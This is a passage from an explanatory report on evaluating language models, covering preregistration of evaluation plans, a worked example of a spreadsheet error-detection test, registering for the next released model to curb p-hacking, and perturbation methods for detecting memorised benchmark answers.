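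Vaccaro also asks researchers to report their pilot history: how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the early results shaped their hypotheses. She does not regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct if they disclose it. For similar reasons, researchers who want to show that a finding holds across models or prompts have to list every one they will test beforehand and report them all afterwards.

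Some decisions depend on pilot results, so the template allows staged designs, in which researchers register a rule for making those decisions. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder items from a reserve set. Researchers also declare that they have not started collecting data and say whether they will share the raw outputs and code. They may depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change.

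### The stages of PREP-Eval

Vaccaro's template works best for researchers who already have a hypothesis. Many evaluations start from a practical decision, such as whether a company should use a model to answer its customers. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol that begins there and has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team writes down why it is running the evaluation, who will use the result, exactly which system it will test and how precise the answer has to be. It also lists its money, staff, computing power and likely obstacles.
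2. **Evaluation design.** The team compares possible methods, justifies its choice and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It draws up a timetable, collects comments and files the plan in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** It runs pilots, then the full test, and cleans the data.
5. **Data analysis.** It looks over the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how robust the results are.
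6. **Conclusions and review.** It writes the final report, explains every departure from the plan and files the report next to the original registration.

Carro and colleagues distinguish a project's purpose from its technical objectives, using the example of comparing two face-recognition systems. The purpose is to find out whether a new technique is better than the old one, worse or no different. The technical objectives define "better" in terms of five measures of accuracy, the groups to compare by race, gender and age, and conditions such as lighting and movement. Without these objectives, a team could choose whichever measure favoured the new system.

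Registering the plan at the end of phase 3 lets outsiders check the report against it. Carro and colleagues complain that the system cards of leading developers, the documents that accompany a new model, contain little about why the developer chose certain benchmarks or whether it ran others. If the developer had registered its list beforehand, readers would notice a missing benchmark. If the test is sensitive, a review board or another trusted party can hold the registration privately. According to Carro and colleagues, public registration also discourages people from running a study first and registering it later, because they would have to run it again if readers asked for changes to the plan.

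Under the protocol, the team may still adjust the plan after a pilot in phase 4 and the analysis after a first look at the data in phase 5. An analysis changed in phase 5 is exploratory, even if the team documents the change carefully. Evidence for the protocol is limited so far. Carro and colleagues worked through six cases, but five recast existing studies in the protocol's format and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows whether registration would have changed a result. They advise against using the protocol for purely exploratory work, very urgent tests or routine evaluations with settled methods.

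### Searching for the best performance

Fixing the prompt in advance suits many experiments but can defeat the purpose of a capability evaluation. If the goal is to measure the best a model can do, an evaluator who registers one mediocre prompt and never improves it will underestimate the model. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and it includes rewriting prompts, supplying tools, choosing the best of several answers and building a scaffold. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques raised performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

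Searching for a good prompt is legitimate, but it makes the hypothesis that some prompt works hard to refute. One successful prompt confirms it, but even after fifty failures, the next prompt might still work. An evaluator can therefore keep searching in the hope of a success, or stop early in the hope of reporting a failure. The plan can prevent both by fixing in advance how the search will be run, while leaving the final prompt open.

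The search budget sets how many configurations the evaluator may try, how many hours people may spend on them and how much computing they may use. It also affects which users the result is informative about. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing power. A search that takes an afternoon is informative about what a casual user could get out of a model, but much less informative about what a well-funded team could.

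The evaluator also has to search on different items from those that produce the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guide recommends three separate sets:

- two to five items for trying things out by hand;
- a development set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings;
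- a final set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator does not look at until the search is over.

The percentages are only a starting point, because what matters is the number of items in each set.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used such a split to study whether models can predict their own behaviour. They chose the best settings for each prediction method on development items, froze them and scored them once on the test items. They wrote down their claims before looking at the test results. To avoid favouring the strongest models, they chose the settings on six smaller models and applied them unchanged to the frontier models. They found that tuning the settings for each frontier model would have added little.

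A plan should also distinguish faults in the test from failures of the model. If a file will not open because of a bug in the evaluator's software, the evaluator can reasonably fix the bug during the final run. If the model misreads a table, the evaluator may write a clearer instruction only while still working on the development items.

Finally, the evaluator has to state in the plan which result would count as failure and what they could then claim. The International Network's definition of preregistration includes draft reports of the results, which the team reviews and approves before it starts work on the model. A team that writes its conclusions with blanks for the numbers has to decide beforehand what a low number would mean.

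### An example: finding errors in spreadsheets

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether an invented model, M, can find errors in spreadsheets. Its evaluator might register the following plan.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The firm will decide whether to use M for a first check of clients' workbooks. |
| Hypotheses | H1: M finds the error in more than 80% of faulty workbooks. H2: M answers "no error" for more than 80% of correct workbooks. |
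| Model | M, version 2026-11-02, through the developer's own interface. The software checks the version after every call and stops if it differs. |
| Items | 365 workbooks, each from a different small business: 5 for trying things out, 60 for development (40 faulty, 20 correct) and 300 for the final test (200 faulty, 100 correct). A colleague outside the search keeps the final set. |
| Errors | Each faulty workbook has one planted error: a total that leaves out a row, a formula that points to the wrong cell, or a typed number in place of a formula. |
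| Starting prompt | "This workbook contains one error or none. Reply with the address of the faulty cell, or with 'no error'." |
| Settings | Default temperature, highest reasoning setting, at most ten minutes and 50,000 tokens per workbook. M may run Python code. |
| Search | At most 30 configurations, 40 working hours and $2,000 of computing, within the settings above. The search ends at the first limit. The evaluator keeps the configuration with the most correct answers on the 60 development workbooks, or the cheapest of these if there is a tie, and files it before opening the final set. |
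| Final test | One run, with one answer per workbook. |
| Retries | Only after a network error or a fault in the evaluator's software. |
| Refusals | Refusals and unreadable replies count as wrong. The report also gives their number. |
| Analysis | A1 and A2: a 95% Wilson interval for the share of correct answers on the faulty workbooks (H1) and on the correct ones (H2). A hypothesis passes if its whole interval lies above 80%. |
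| Pilot history | Two prompts, tried with an earlier version of M on four workbooks that are in none of the sets. M found three of the four errors. |
| Exploratory analysis | Which kinds of error M misses, and how the starting prompt performs on the final set. |

The test includes correct workbooks because a model that reports an error in every workbook would be useless to the firm, however many real errors it found. The evaluator also registers how the conclusion will be worded for each possible result, and will publish that wording with the scores and intervals.

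| Errors found (of 200) | Correct workbooks passed (of 100) | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 172 or more | 88 or more | "In the chosen configuration, M finds more than 80% of single planted errors of these three kinds in small-business workbooks, and answers 'no error' for more than 80% of correct ones." |
| 172 or more | 87 or fewer | "In the chosen configuration, M finds more than 80% of these errors. The test did not show that it passes more than 80% of correct workbooks." |
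| 149 to 171 | any number | "The test did not settle whether M finds more than 80% of these errors in the chosen configuration." |
| 148 or fewer | any number | "The configuration chosen within the search budget finds fewer than 80% of these errors. A longer search might produce a better one." |

Another rule covers refusals, because a model may refuse a question it could answer. If counting refusals as correct would raise a score of 148 or lower to 149 or more, the evaluator uses the "did not settle" wording.

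The limits come from the Wilson interval, which starts at 80.5% for a score of 172 out of 200 and ends at 79.6% for a score of 148. These are the nearest scores on either side of 80% whose intervals exclude it. None of the wordings covers auditing accounts, errors that people make by accident or other models. A score of 148 or lower does not justify claiming that M cannot do the task, because the evaluator tried at most 30 configurations.

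The plan puts more workbooks in the final set than the International Network's rule of thumb, which would put only 73 to 110 of the 365 there. The larger final set makes the interval narrower but the search for the best prompt less reliable. With 60 development workbooks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so one of two similar prompts may score higher by chance. The final score would still be a fair estimate for the winning prompt, but that prompt might not be the best one the evaluator tried.

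Before filing the plan, the evaluator can calculate how often the test would give a clear answer. If M's true success rate on faulty workbooks is 90%, M will reach 172 about 97% of the time. If the true rate is 85%, M will reach 172 only about 40% of the time, and the test will usually be inconclusive. To recognise a true rate of 85% in 80% of cases, the evaluator would need about 470 faulty workbooks in the final set.

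## Does preregistration make findings about models more reliable?

Most of the evidence on preregistration comes from research on people. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports the results of repeating 100 psychology studies with large samples and, where possible, the original materials. The effects were about half the size of the original ones, and only 36% of the repeats gave a significant result, compared with 97% of the original studies. Chance explains little of this gap, since according to *P in the right place*, about 92% of the repeats should have been significant if the original effects had been real and accurately measured.

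A larger study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), had less bleak results. Researchers retested 274 claims from 164 papers and confirmed 151 of them, or 55%. The figure is 49% when each paper has equal weight. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats.

Both projects show that many published findings fail when someone repeats the study. Neither project tested preregistration, so they don't show how many findings would have held up if the original researchers had registered a plan.

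### Registered studies and ordinary ones

Researchers have also compared registered studies with ordinary ones. The differences are largest for registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* compares 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

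Parapsychology is an unusual test of preregistration because most scientists believe that telepathy and similar powers do not exist, so nearly every significant result should be a false positive. *Registered reports* gives figures from a parapsychology journal that tried the format early. In the journal's unregistered papers, 28.4% of the statistical tests were significant, compared with 8.4% in its registered reports. The confidence interval for the lower figure, 4% to 17%, includes the 5% expected by chance.

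There is some evidence that duller or weaker studies do not explain why there are fewer positive results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated registered reports and standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and overall quality, and saw no difference in novelty or creativity.

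The evidence is different for ordinary preregistration, where researchers file a plan that no journal has reviewed. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same years. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group but found almost the same share, 69% against 68%. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but chance could explain the difference. The groups differed clearly in planning, with preregistered studies more often including a power analysis (55% against 23%) and having a median sample of 216 people instead of 116.

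Vaccaro reads the early evidence more favourably, as a sign that preregistration reduces selective reporting. But van den Akker and colleagues review three earlier comparisons that found fewer positive results in preregistered studies, and all three included registered reports. The benefit may come mainly from the journal's promise to publish a registered report whatever its results. The new comparison also has a weakness, because its researchers counted results differently in the two groups. In the preregistered studies they looked up the result for each registered hypothesis, while in the others they counted every test that was not a routine check or openly exploratory.

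None of these comparisons can show that registration caused the differences, because researchers chose whether to register. Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that those who register may be more junior or more conscientious. Such people might have produced careful studies anyway. Authors may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, since the journal will still publish a negative result.

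### When the model already exists

Unlike a psychologist who files a plan before recruiting anyone, an evaluator testing a model that has already been released can know the results before filing. She can run the whole experiment, keep the prompt that worked, file the plan and then repeat the run. The plan's date would be accurate and the second run would follow the plan exactly, so neither would reveal the first run.

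*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented story about the Greek physician Hippocrates. He suspects that compassion is located in the heart and rational thought in the brain, and he has ten soldiers with brain injuries to study. He looks at all ten before registering anything, sees that the idea about the heart does not fit, and registers only the idea about the brain. His prediction therefore describes what he has already seen, and nobody learns that his other idea failed.

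They present the debate as a dialogue between Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Zeny proposes solving the Hippocrates problem by registering studies before collecting the data. Socart objects that this allows only one registered study per dataset, which would exclude most language research, since few papers introduce new data. Zeny replies that pressure to build new test sets would be welcome, because the whole field tunes its methods to the old ones.

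### Waiting for the next model

Researchers can also keep their questions and wait for a new model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. Under their protocol, a researcher tries out prompts and settings on current models, then registers the final choice and a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher runs the registered analysis on the first qualifying model to come out. Nobody outside the developer can tune a prompt to a model that has not been released, and a prompt tuned to one model often loses its effect on the next.

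The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. It can name model families, set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and specify how to handle new families.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read 100 peer reviews of scientific papers and labelled each as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before language models were widely available to the public, so the true share of AI-written reviews was 0%. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days for one person, and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs. A dishonest researcher might want to show that AI writes many peer reviews, or that a diet begun between the two days works.

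Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations. Some used a plain question, and others added worked examples, changed the sampling settings or presented ten items at once. Several prompts favoured the desired answer, for instance by suggesting that people might have switched to healthier food on the second day. A configuration counted as a successful hack if its result was at least 3 percentage points above the true value. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released, skipping models that gave no usable replies.

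| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | later day lower in 50% |
| Counted as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for the share blocked | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

In the clearest hack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the 100 reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but 11 to 13 when given them in batches of ten. A researcher could have reported that AI wrote 13% of the reviews. The next models that gave usable replies flagged no reviews under the same batch configurations.

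In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) were hacks, meaning that they reached 53%. A configuration that had hacked one model succeeded on the next in 27% of cases, hardly above the overall rate, so most of the diary hacks were probably luck. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give as the threshold for conventional significance. The protocol removed these hacks much as a fresh test set removes the lead of a prompt that won by chance. In the review task, 12% of all usable combinations were hacks, but 26% of the hacks carried over to the next model. Some configurations do push different models in the same direction, and waiting for the next model protects less against those.

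Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the model released just before the registration, which appears to be GPT-5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the share blocked runs from about 49% to 97%. GPT-5.4 was too new to be on the registered list of pilot models, but using GPT-5.3 Chat instead would make the count five out of five, so the conclusion does not depend on that choice.

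A determined researcher could try to pick a configuration that will carry over. Thomas and colleagues simulated this by registering either the configuration with the most extreme result or the one that had hacked the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least half when they allowed only models from a single company, though some of those groups of models were very small.

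To check whether the safeguard also hid real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a second run of the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

Using a newer model does not replace preregistration, which protects findings because researchers give up searching through configurations. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher who registers nothing can try hundreds more.

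### From instruments to capabilities

Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for research that uses a model as an instrument. The diary study's claim is about diets, so researchers can test it with any model that reads diaries well enough. In a capability evaluation, the model is the object of study. If a company wants to know whether model M can find errors in spreadsheets, it cannot learn this by testing M's successor, which may succeed where M fails or fail where M succeeds.

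The protocol works better for general claims. "Asking a model to check its own work improves its accuracy on spreadsheets" is a claim about a method, so the next model is a fair test of it. The next model can also test the claim that "the best available models can find these errors". But newer models are usually more capable, so waiting makes it easier to confirm that models can do something and harder to confirm that they cannot.

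To test a claim about M itself, an evaluator needs unseen questions instead of an unreleased model. The evaluator can register the plan and then have someone else write the final test items, or use items that a colleague has kept hidden. Waiting for a model's release also doesn't restrain its developer, whose staff can run the model long before the public can. To make a credible claim about its own new model, a developer needs test items that its staff have not seen.

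### A plan that stopped its own study

A preregistered plan can also expose a failure that researchers could easily have hidden. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to test whether one language model could read part of another model's worked solution to an arithmetic problem with an exact answer and judge whether the final answer would be right. They first had to show that the judging model's readings met a level of stability they had fixed in advance. The readings were not stable enough, so they never tested the idea.

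In one check, the judge rated four solutions to each problem and later rated some of them again. The plan required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, but the result was 0.40. In a second check, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical requests to the same model a day later, each asking it to rank ten solutions. The plan required 99 identical rankings, but they got 78. No request failed, and the model's name and all other recorded details were unchanged.

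The judge would have looked much more stable on the same 100 replays by other measures. Its top choice was the same in 95 of them, and 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons between solutions came out in the same order. Zhu and Zhang could have called the judge "nearly stable" if they had chosen the measure afterwards, but their plan fixed the measure in advance.

They then looked for the cause and found that in about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, which left little to rank. The typical smallest gap between two solutions' ratings was ten million times smaller than the change from one rating to the next. More data would not have helped, since in a simulation of 748,000 calls to the judge, the first check failed in all 500 trials.

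The passing of a day did not cause the second failure. In new preregistered runs, the judge repeated its exact ranking about 80% of the time, whether the runs were on the same day or on different days. Models from four companies did so between 74% and 88% of the time. When an open model ran on a dedicated server with software meant to make its output repeatable, 98.7% of the rankings agreed while the server was quiet and 89% when it was busy.

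Preregistration kept Zhu and Zhang from overstating the judge's stability, but it did not ensure that they chose a useful standard. They set both thresholds without first measuring how stable such a judge could be, and they concluded that no judge of this kind could have passed. A pilot of about a thousand calls would have shown this, whereas the two projects made nearly 53,000 attempts. The 99% requirement may also have been stricter than many uses need. For example, someone who only wants the best of ten solutions can accept a judge whose first choice is the same 95% of the time.

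### Objections and replies

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, use language models as stand-ins for people in economics experiments. Vaccaro quotes their view that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. She disagrees, because high costs used to discourage researchers from trying every version of an experiment, and something else must now do so. She compares this to meta-analysis, where researchers pool published studies. This costs almost nothing, yet registries for meta-analyses now have wide support because there are so many ways to choose the papers and the outcomes.

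Vaccaro argues that publishing code for others to rerun does not replace preregistration, because the code reproduces only the version the researchers chose to publish. It leaves out the prompts and models they tried first, and reviewers lack the time and budget to search for them. Søgaard and colleagues think language researchers need preregistration less than medical researchers do, because open data and fast experiments let others replicate studies and quickly correct mistakes. Their argument is reasonable for models that anyone can download, but weaker for commercial models, which developers may change or withdraw before anyone repeats the test.

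Researchers can also evade the rules by searching for a result in secret and then filing a plan. Socart fears that preregistration would then become "a bottleneck for the honest few". Vaccaro's template asks for the history of pilot tests, and she argues that a false statement on a dated record is riskier than saying nothing, especially if the researcher also has to share the raw outputs. A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that one registry blocks nearly identical plans, and another makes every plan public after a set period. These measures make cheating harder, but only using a model or a set of questions that the researcher could not have seen prevents it.

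Another criticism is that any registered prompt is just one of thousands, so its result may not generalise. Vaccaro accepts this but replies that a plan can cover many prompts, models and settings if it specifies a rule for combining the results.

The worry that preregistration will discourage exploration is harder to dismiss. Socart cites a study of multilingual BERT, an early language model trained on many languages. The study found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, even across different scripts, and that this worked best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have listed these findings beforehand. Zeny answers, as Vaccaro does, that exploratory work need not be registered as long as researchers label it as exploratory. Socart replies that if journals come to treat registration as a sign of quality, supervisors will steer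 their students towards safe hypotheses. Zeny says he would welcome that bias, so the two disagree about what kind of research the field needs more of.

Søgaard and colleagues add a case in which sticking too closely to a plan does harm. Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat its rivals, but another technique wins on three datasets. Ann reports the winner as if she had predicted it. Bob searches for new datasets until the technique he expected to win does. Both mislead their readers, but only Ann's paper contains a useful finding. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to reclassify a registered study as exploratory, so that Ann could publish her result honestly.

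Preregistration also cannot make negative results easy to establish, because the next setting might always work, just as the next prompt might. A journal that promises to publish a failure removes one obstacle, but the failure still applies only to what the researcher tried. Socart also suspects that people who announce a hypothesis publicly will defend it more stubbornly.

Søgaard and colleagues end by proposing a compromise in which preregistration is required only where a false positive could do serious harm. Reviewers could then reject an unregistered paper that claims to confirm a hypothesis about a medical or legal decision system, for example, unless its authors relabelled it as exploratory. They mean plans that reviewers approve, as in a registered report, and some of their objections, such as the extra work for reviewers, apply less to a plan that a researcher simply files online.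 The compromise also fits the evidence from psychology, where the reviewed format has the stronger record. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can check prescriptions has good reason to seek such a review, but a programmer choosing between two prompts for a hobby project does not.

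## How can changing the questions show whether a model is recalling answers?

Registering a plan does not show whether the model saw the questions during training. Developers rarely publish their training data, so evaluators usually have to look for signs of recall in the model's answers. One way is to change a question deliberately, which researchers call a perturbation, and see how the answer changes. A model that is recalling the answer may repeat it, like a pupil who has memorised the answer 13 and still says 13 when the numbers in the problem change.

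### One problem, changed seven ways

For example, the invented test includes the problem "Ana has 12 apples, gives away a third of them and buys 5 more; how many does she have?" The answer is 12 − 4 + 5 = 13.

| Change | New version | A model that works it out | A model that recalls the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "After giving away a third of her 12 apples, Ana buys 5. What is her total?" | 13 | 13 if it recognises the problem, otherwise a guess |
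| New names | Tomás has pears | 13 | 13 if it recognises the problem, otherwise a guess |
| New numbers | 18 apples instead of 12 | 17 | 13 |
| Reversed condition | Ana keeps a third and gives away the rest | 9 | 13 |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Her brother has 7 plums." | 13 | 13 |
| Needed words removed | "some apples" instead of "12 apples" | says that a number is missing | 13 |
| Changed rule | "All numbers are in base 9. Ana has 36 apples…" | 30 | 13, or 29 by ordinary arithmetic |

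In base 9, "36" means 3 × 9 + 6, or 33 apples. Removing a third of them, 11, leaves 22, and with 5 more Ana has 27, written "30" in base 9. A model that applies the usual steps in base 10 gets 36 − 12 + 5 = 29.

Changing the numbers, reversing a condition or removing a number helps show whether a model is recalling an answer, because a model that remembers the original answer will then reply differently from one that calculates. A paraphrase, a new name or an irrelevant sentence is less informative about recall because the answer is still 13, which a model could reach either way. The irrelevant sentence mainly exposes a different shortcut, in which a model combines every number it sees and answers 20.

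### Do memorised answers break or survive?

Researchers have made seemingly contradictory predictions about memorised items. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) predict that a model's performance on such items will drop sharply under small changes. For example, GPT-4o's completion of a memorised Shakespeare poem gets abruptly worse once the prompt contains errors, while its performance on a recent BBC text that it could not have seen declines gradually. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) predict that a model will still give the memorised answer after a small edit that changes the problem's meaning, because it matches the edited problem to the original.

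The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of change in mind. If a question is changed so that Ana has 18 apples, a model may still recall the old answer, 13, but that answer is now wrong, so its score falls. The main uncertainty is about paraphrases. Liu and colleagues think recall may fail when a question is paraphrased, and Djiré and colleagues agree. But Djiré and colleagues also concede that a model may learn to tolerate small changes in the wording of an item it has seen very many times. Such a model would answer every paraphrase of that item correctly, even if it could not solve a new problem.

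An evaluator can separate these cases by using both kinds of change and looking at the wrong answers:

- A model that answers 13 to the paraphrase and 17 to the version with 18 apples is probably working the problem out.
- If it answers 13 to both, it probably recognises the problem and recalls the answer.
- If it fails the paraphrase but answers 13 to the version with 18 apples, its recall probably depends on the original wording, which the number edit left almost intact.
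- Other wrong answers, such as 16, suggest an arithmetic slip or a gap in knowledge.

One item proves little, since 13 can also come from overlooking the edit. The pattern becomes informative over hundreds of items.

### Programming and multilingual mathematics

Djiré and colleagues tested eight open programming models on 19 benchmarks, changing the questions only in ways that kept the correct answer the same. They paraphrased instructions or gave variables meaningless names, made these changes stronger in steps, and collected several answers at each step. A question's sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance from one step to the next.

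The model StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, whereas most models stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks of this type. StarCoder's developers had included APPS in its training data, which supports the method. They had also included CodeContest, another benchmark, but StarCoder did not stand out in the same way there. High sensitivity can also mean that a model barely knows how to do the task. All the models were more sensitive when they wrote tests for programs than when they wrote the programs, which Djiré and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task.

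Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Many researchers suspect that models have memorised Defects4J, a collection of software bugs, and CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws. Yet sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned general patterns, though they add that heavy repetition in the training data could also produce low sensitivity. Changing a program so that it needs a different repair might settle the question, but they leave changes to a program's meaning for future work.

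Liu and colleagues tried both kinds of change on 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. They tested three sizes of a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before it answers. First they suppressed the working and kept the problems that a model could still solve in at least one of ten attempts, since those answers might come from memory. Then they either changed one number or paraphrased the problem. The table shows the English results, with model size in billions of parameters (the model's internal numbers).

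| Model size | Old answer after a number edit, no working | The same, with working | Correct after a paraphrase, no working | The same, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

When the models could write out their working, they gave the old answer less often and solved nearly every paraphrase. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but mostly recompute them. The columns for number edits overstate recall because a problem counts if any of the ten attempts gave the old answer. About 10% of the edits also left the correct answer unchanged, so even a model that solved every problem would be counted as recalling those answers.

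*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) also stops models from writing out their working and pairs each original question with a version that has different numbers but is equally difficult. The changed versions are necessary because a strong model may do the whole calculation internally, so a high score without written working does not prove recall. A model that solves the originals without written working but fails the changed versions is much more likely to be remembering answers.

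### Rewording, distraction and missing information

Knowledge questions rarely contain a number to change, so evaluators mostly rearrange them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *PertEval*, changed questions from four subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They paraphrased each question, reversed the order of the options, replaced the letters A–D with U–X, put the options before the question and asked for each option to be judged separately. People and other models rated whether the new versions still tested the same knowledge.

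Li and colleagues give a model credit only when it correctly answers both the original question and a version with all the changes. GPT-4 Turbo got 81.3% of the originals right but only 55.5% of the pairs, and they call the 25.8-percentage-point difference an overestimate of its knowledge. They suspect the model had memorized answers by rote, because it more often picked a wrong option alongside the right one on the changed questions.

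The figure is a poor estimate of recall, however. A model has to succeed twice to get credit for a pair, so ordinary inconsistency lowers the result even if the model has memorised nothing. Paraphrasing alone, which Li and colleagues meant to address contamination, lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 6.6 points. Putting the options first lowered its score by 11.2 points, and also reduced its accuracy on easy questions that all the tested models had got right. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar format.

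Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested how much problems must be changed before a model fails. She took 100 public problems from GSM8K and applied seven families of changes, each at five levels of strength. She says a model "collapses" at the lowest level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems.

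Of the four models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never collapsed under paraphrases, typing errors, new layouts, irrelevant sentences or padding. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, and the small open model Phi-4-mini collapsed at the second level of typing errors. All four eventually collapsed when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the task.

Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable. When needed information was missing, the models flagged this in 92% to 95% of cases. This is good evidence against recitation, because a model reciting answers to these public problems would have given the old number. Three of the models flagged impossible premises, such as Ana giving away 15 of her 12 apples, in only 7% to 8% of cases, and Phi-4-mini did so in 47%. The models usually did the arithmetic anyway, but the scoring does not distinguish the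 original answers from other confident numbers.

### Remembering a method

A model can also memorise a way of solving problems and use it where it does not fit. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes exposure to the test items from exposure to many similar tasks. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after seeing 10,000 it may only need to apply a familiar pattern to the next one, even if the exact text is new. Changing names and numbers does not detect this, because the familiar pattern still works.

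*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two variants of each of 279 difficult competition problems, both with different answers from the original. The simple variant needs the same method as the original, while the hard one needs a different method despite its similar wording. Twelve doctoral students wrote the variants, and a second person checked each answer.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
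|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

MetaMath, a small mathematics model, showed the clearest sign of having memorised problems. It solved 32% of the original problems that the benchmark's makers had published as training material, but only 7% of their simple variants. In the test portion, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of their variants. Because its score fell only on the training material, the drop is unlikely to be due to the variants being harder.

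Huang and colleagues designed the hard variants to need more mathematics, so lower scores on them do not by themselves show that a model misapplied a remembered method. They checked the wrong answers for signs of that mistake. One problem asks how likely it is that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit next to each other. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three are chosen in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

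For most models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard variants matched the original answer. Counting these matches misses cases where a model applies the old method to the new numbers and gets a different wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. Those percentages represent only eight and five errors, and the 95% Wilson interval for o1-mini is 22% to 61%.

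They also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt. This helped nearly all the models on the simple variants. On the hard variants, it corrected many errors but caused new ones on problems the models had solved without it, so most models gained less than 5%.

A larger change is to alter the rules of a task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks and tested models of the time, including GPT-4. For example, the models had to add in base 9, predict the output of a Python-like language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Wu and colleagues checked separately whether a model had understood each new rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that answers "20" when given "18" has understood the rule.

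The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures specific to familiar conditions. That conclusion holds only if both versions are equally hard. People who have always counted in tens would probably make more mistakes in base 9 too, so a lower score shows that practice matters but not that the skill is absent.

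### From a template to a result

An evaluator who wants to test for recall with new numbers can proceed as follows.

1. **Write templates.** Replace the names and numbers in each item with variables, and write a formula for the answer. If Ana starts with n apples and buys b, the answer is 2n/3 + b, and n has to be a multiple of 3.
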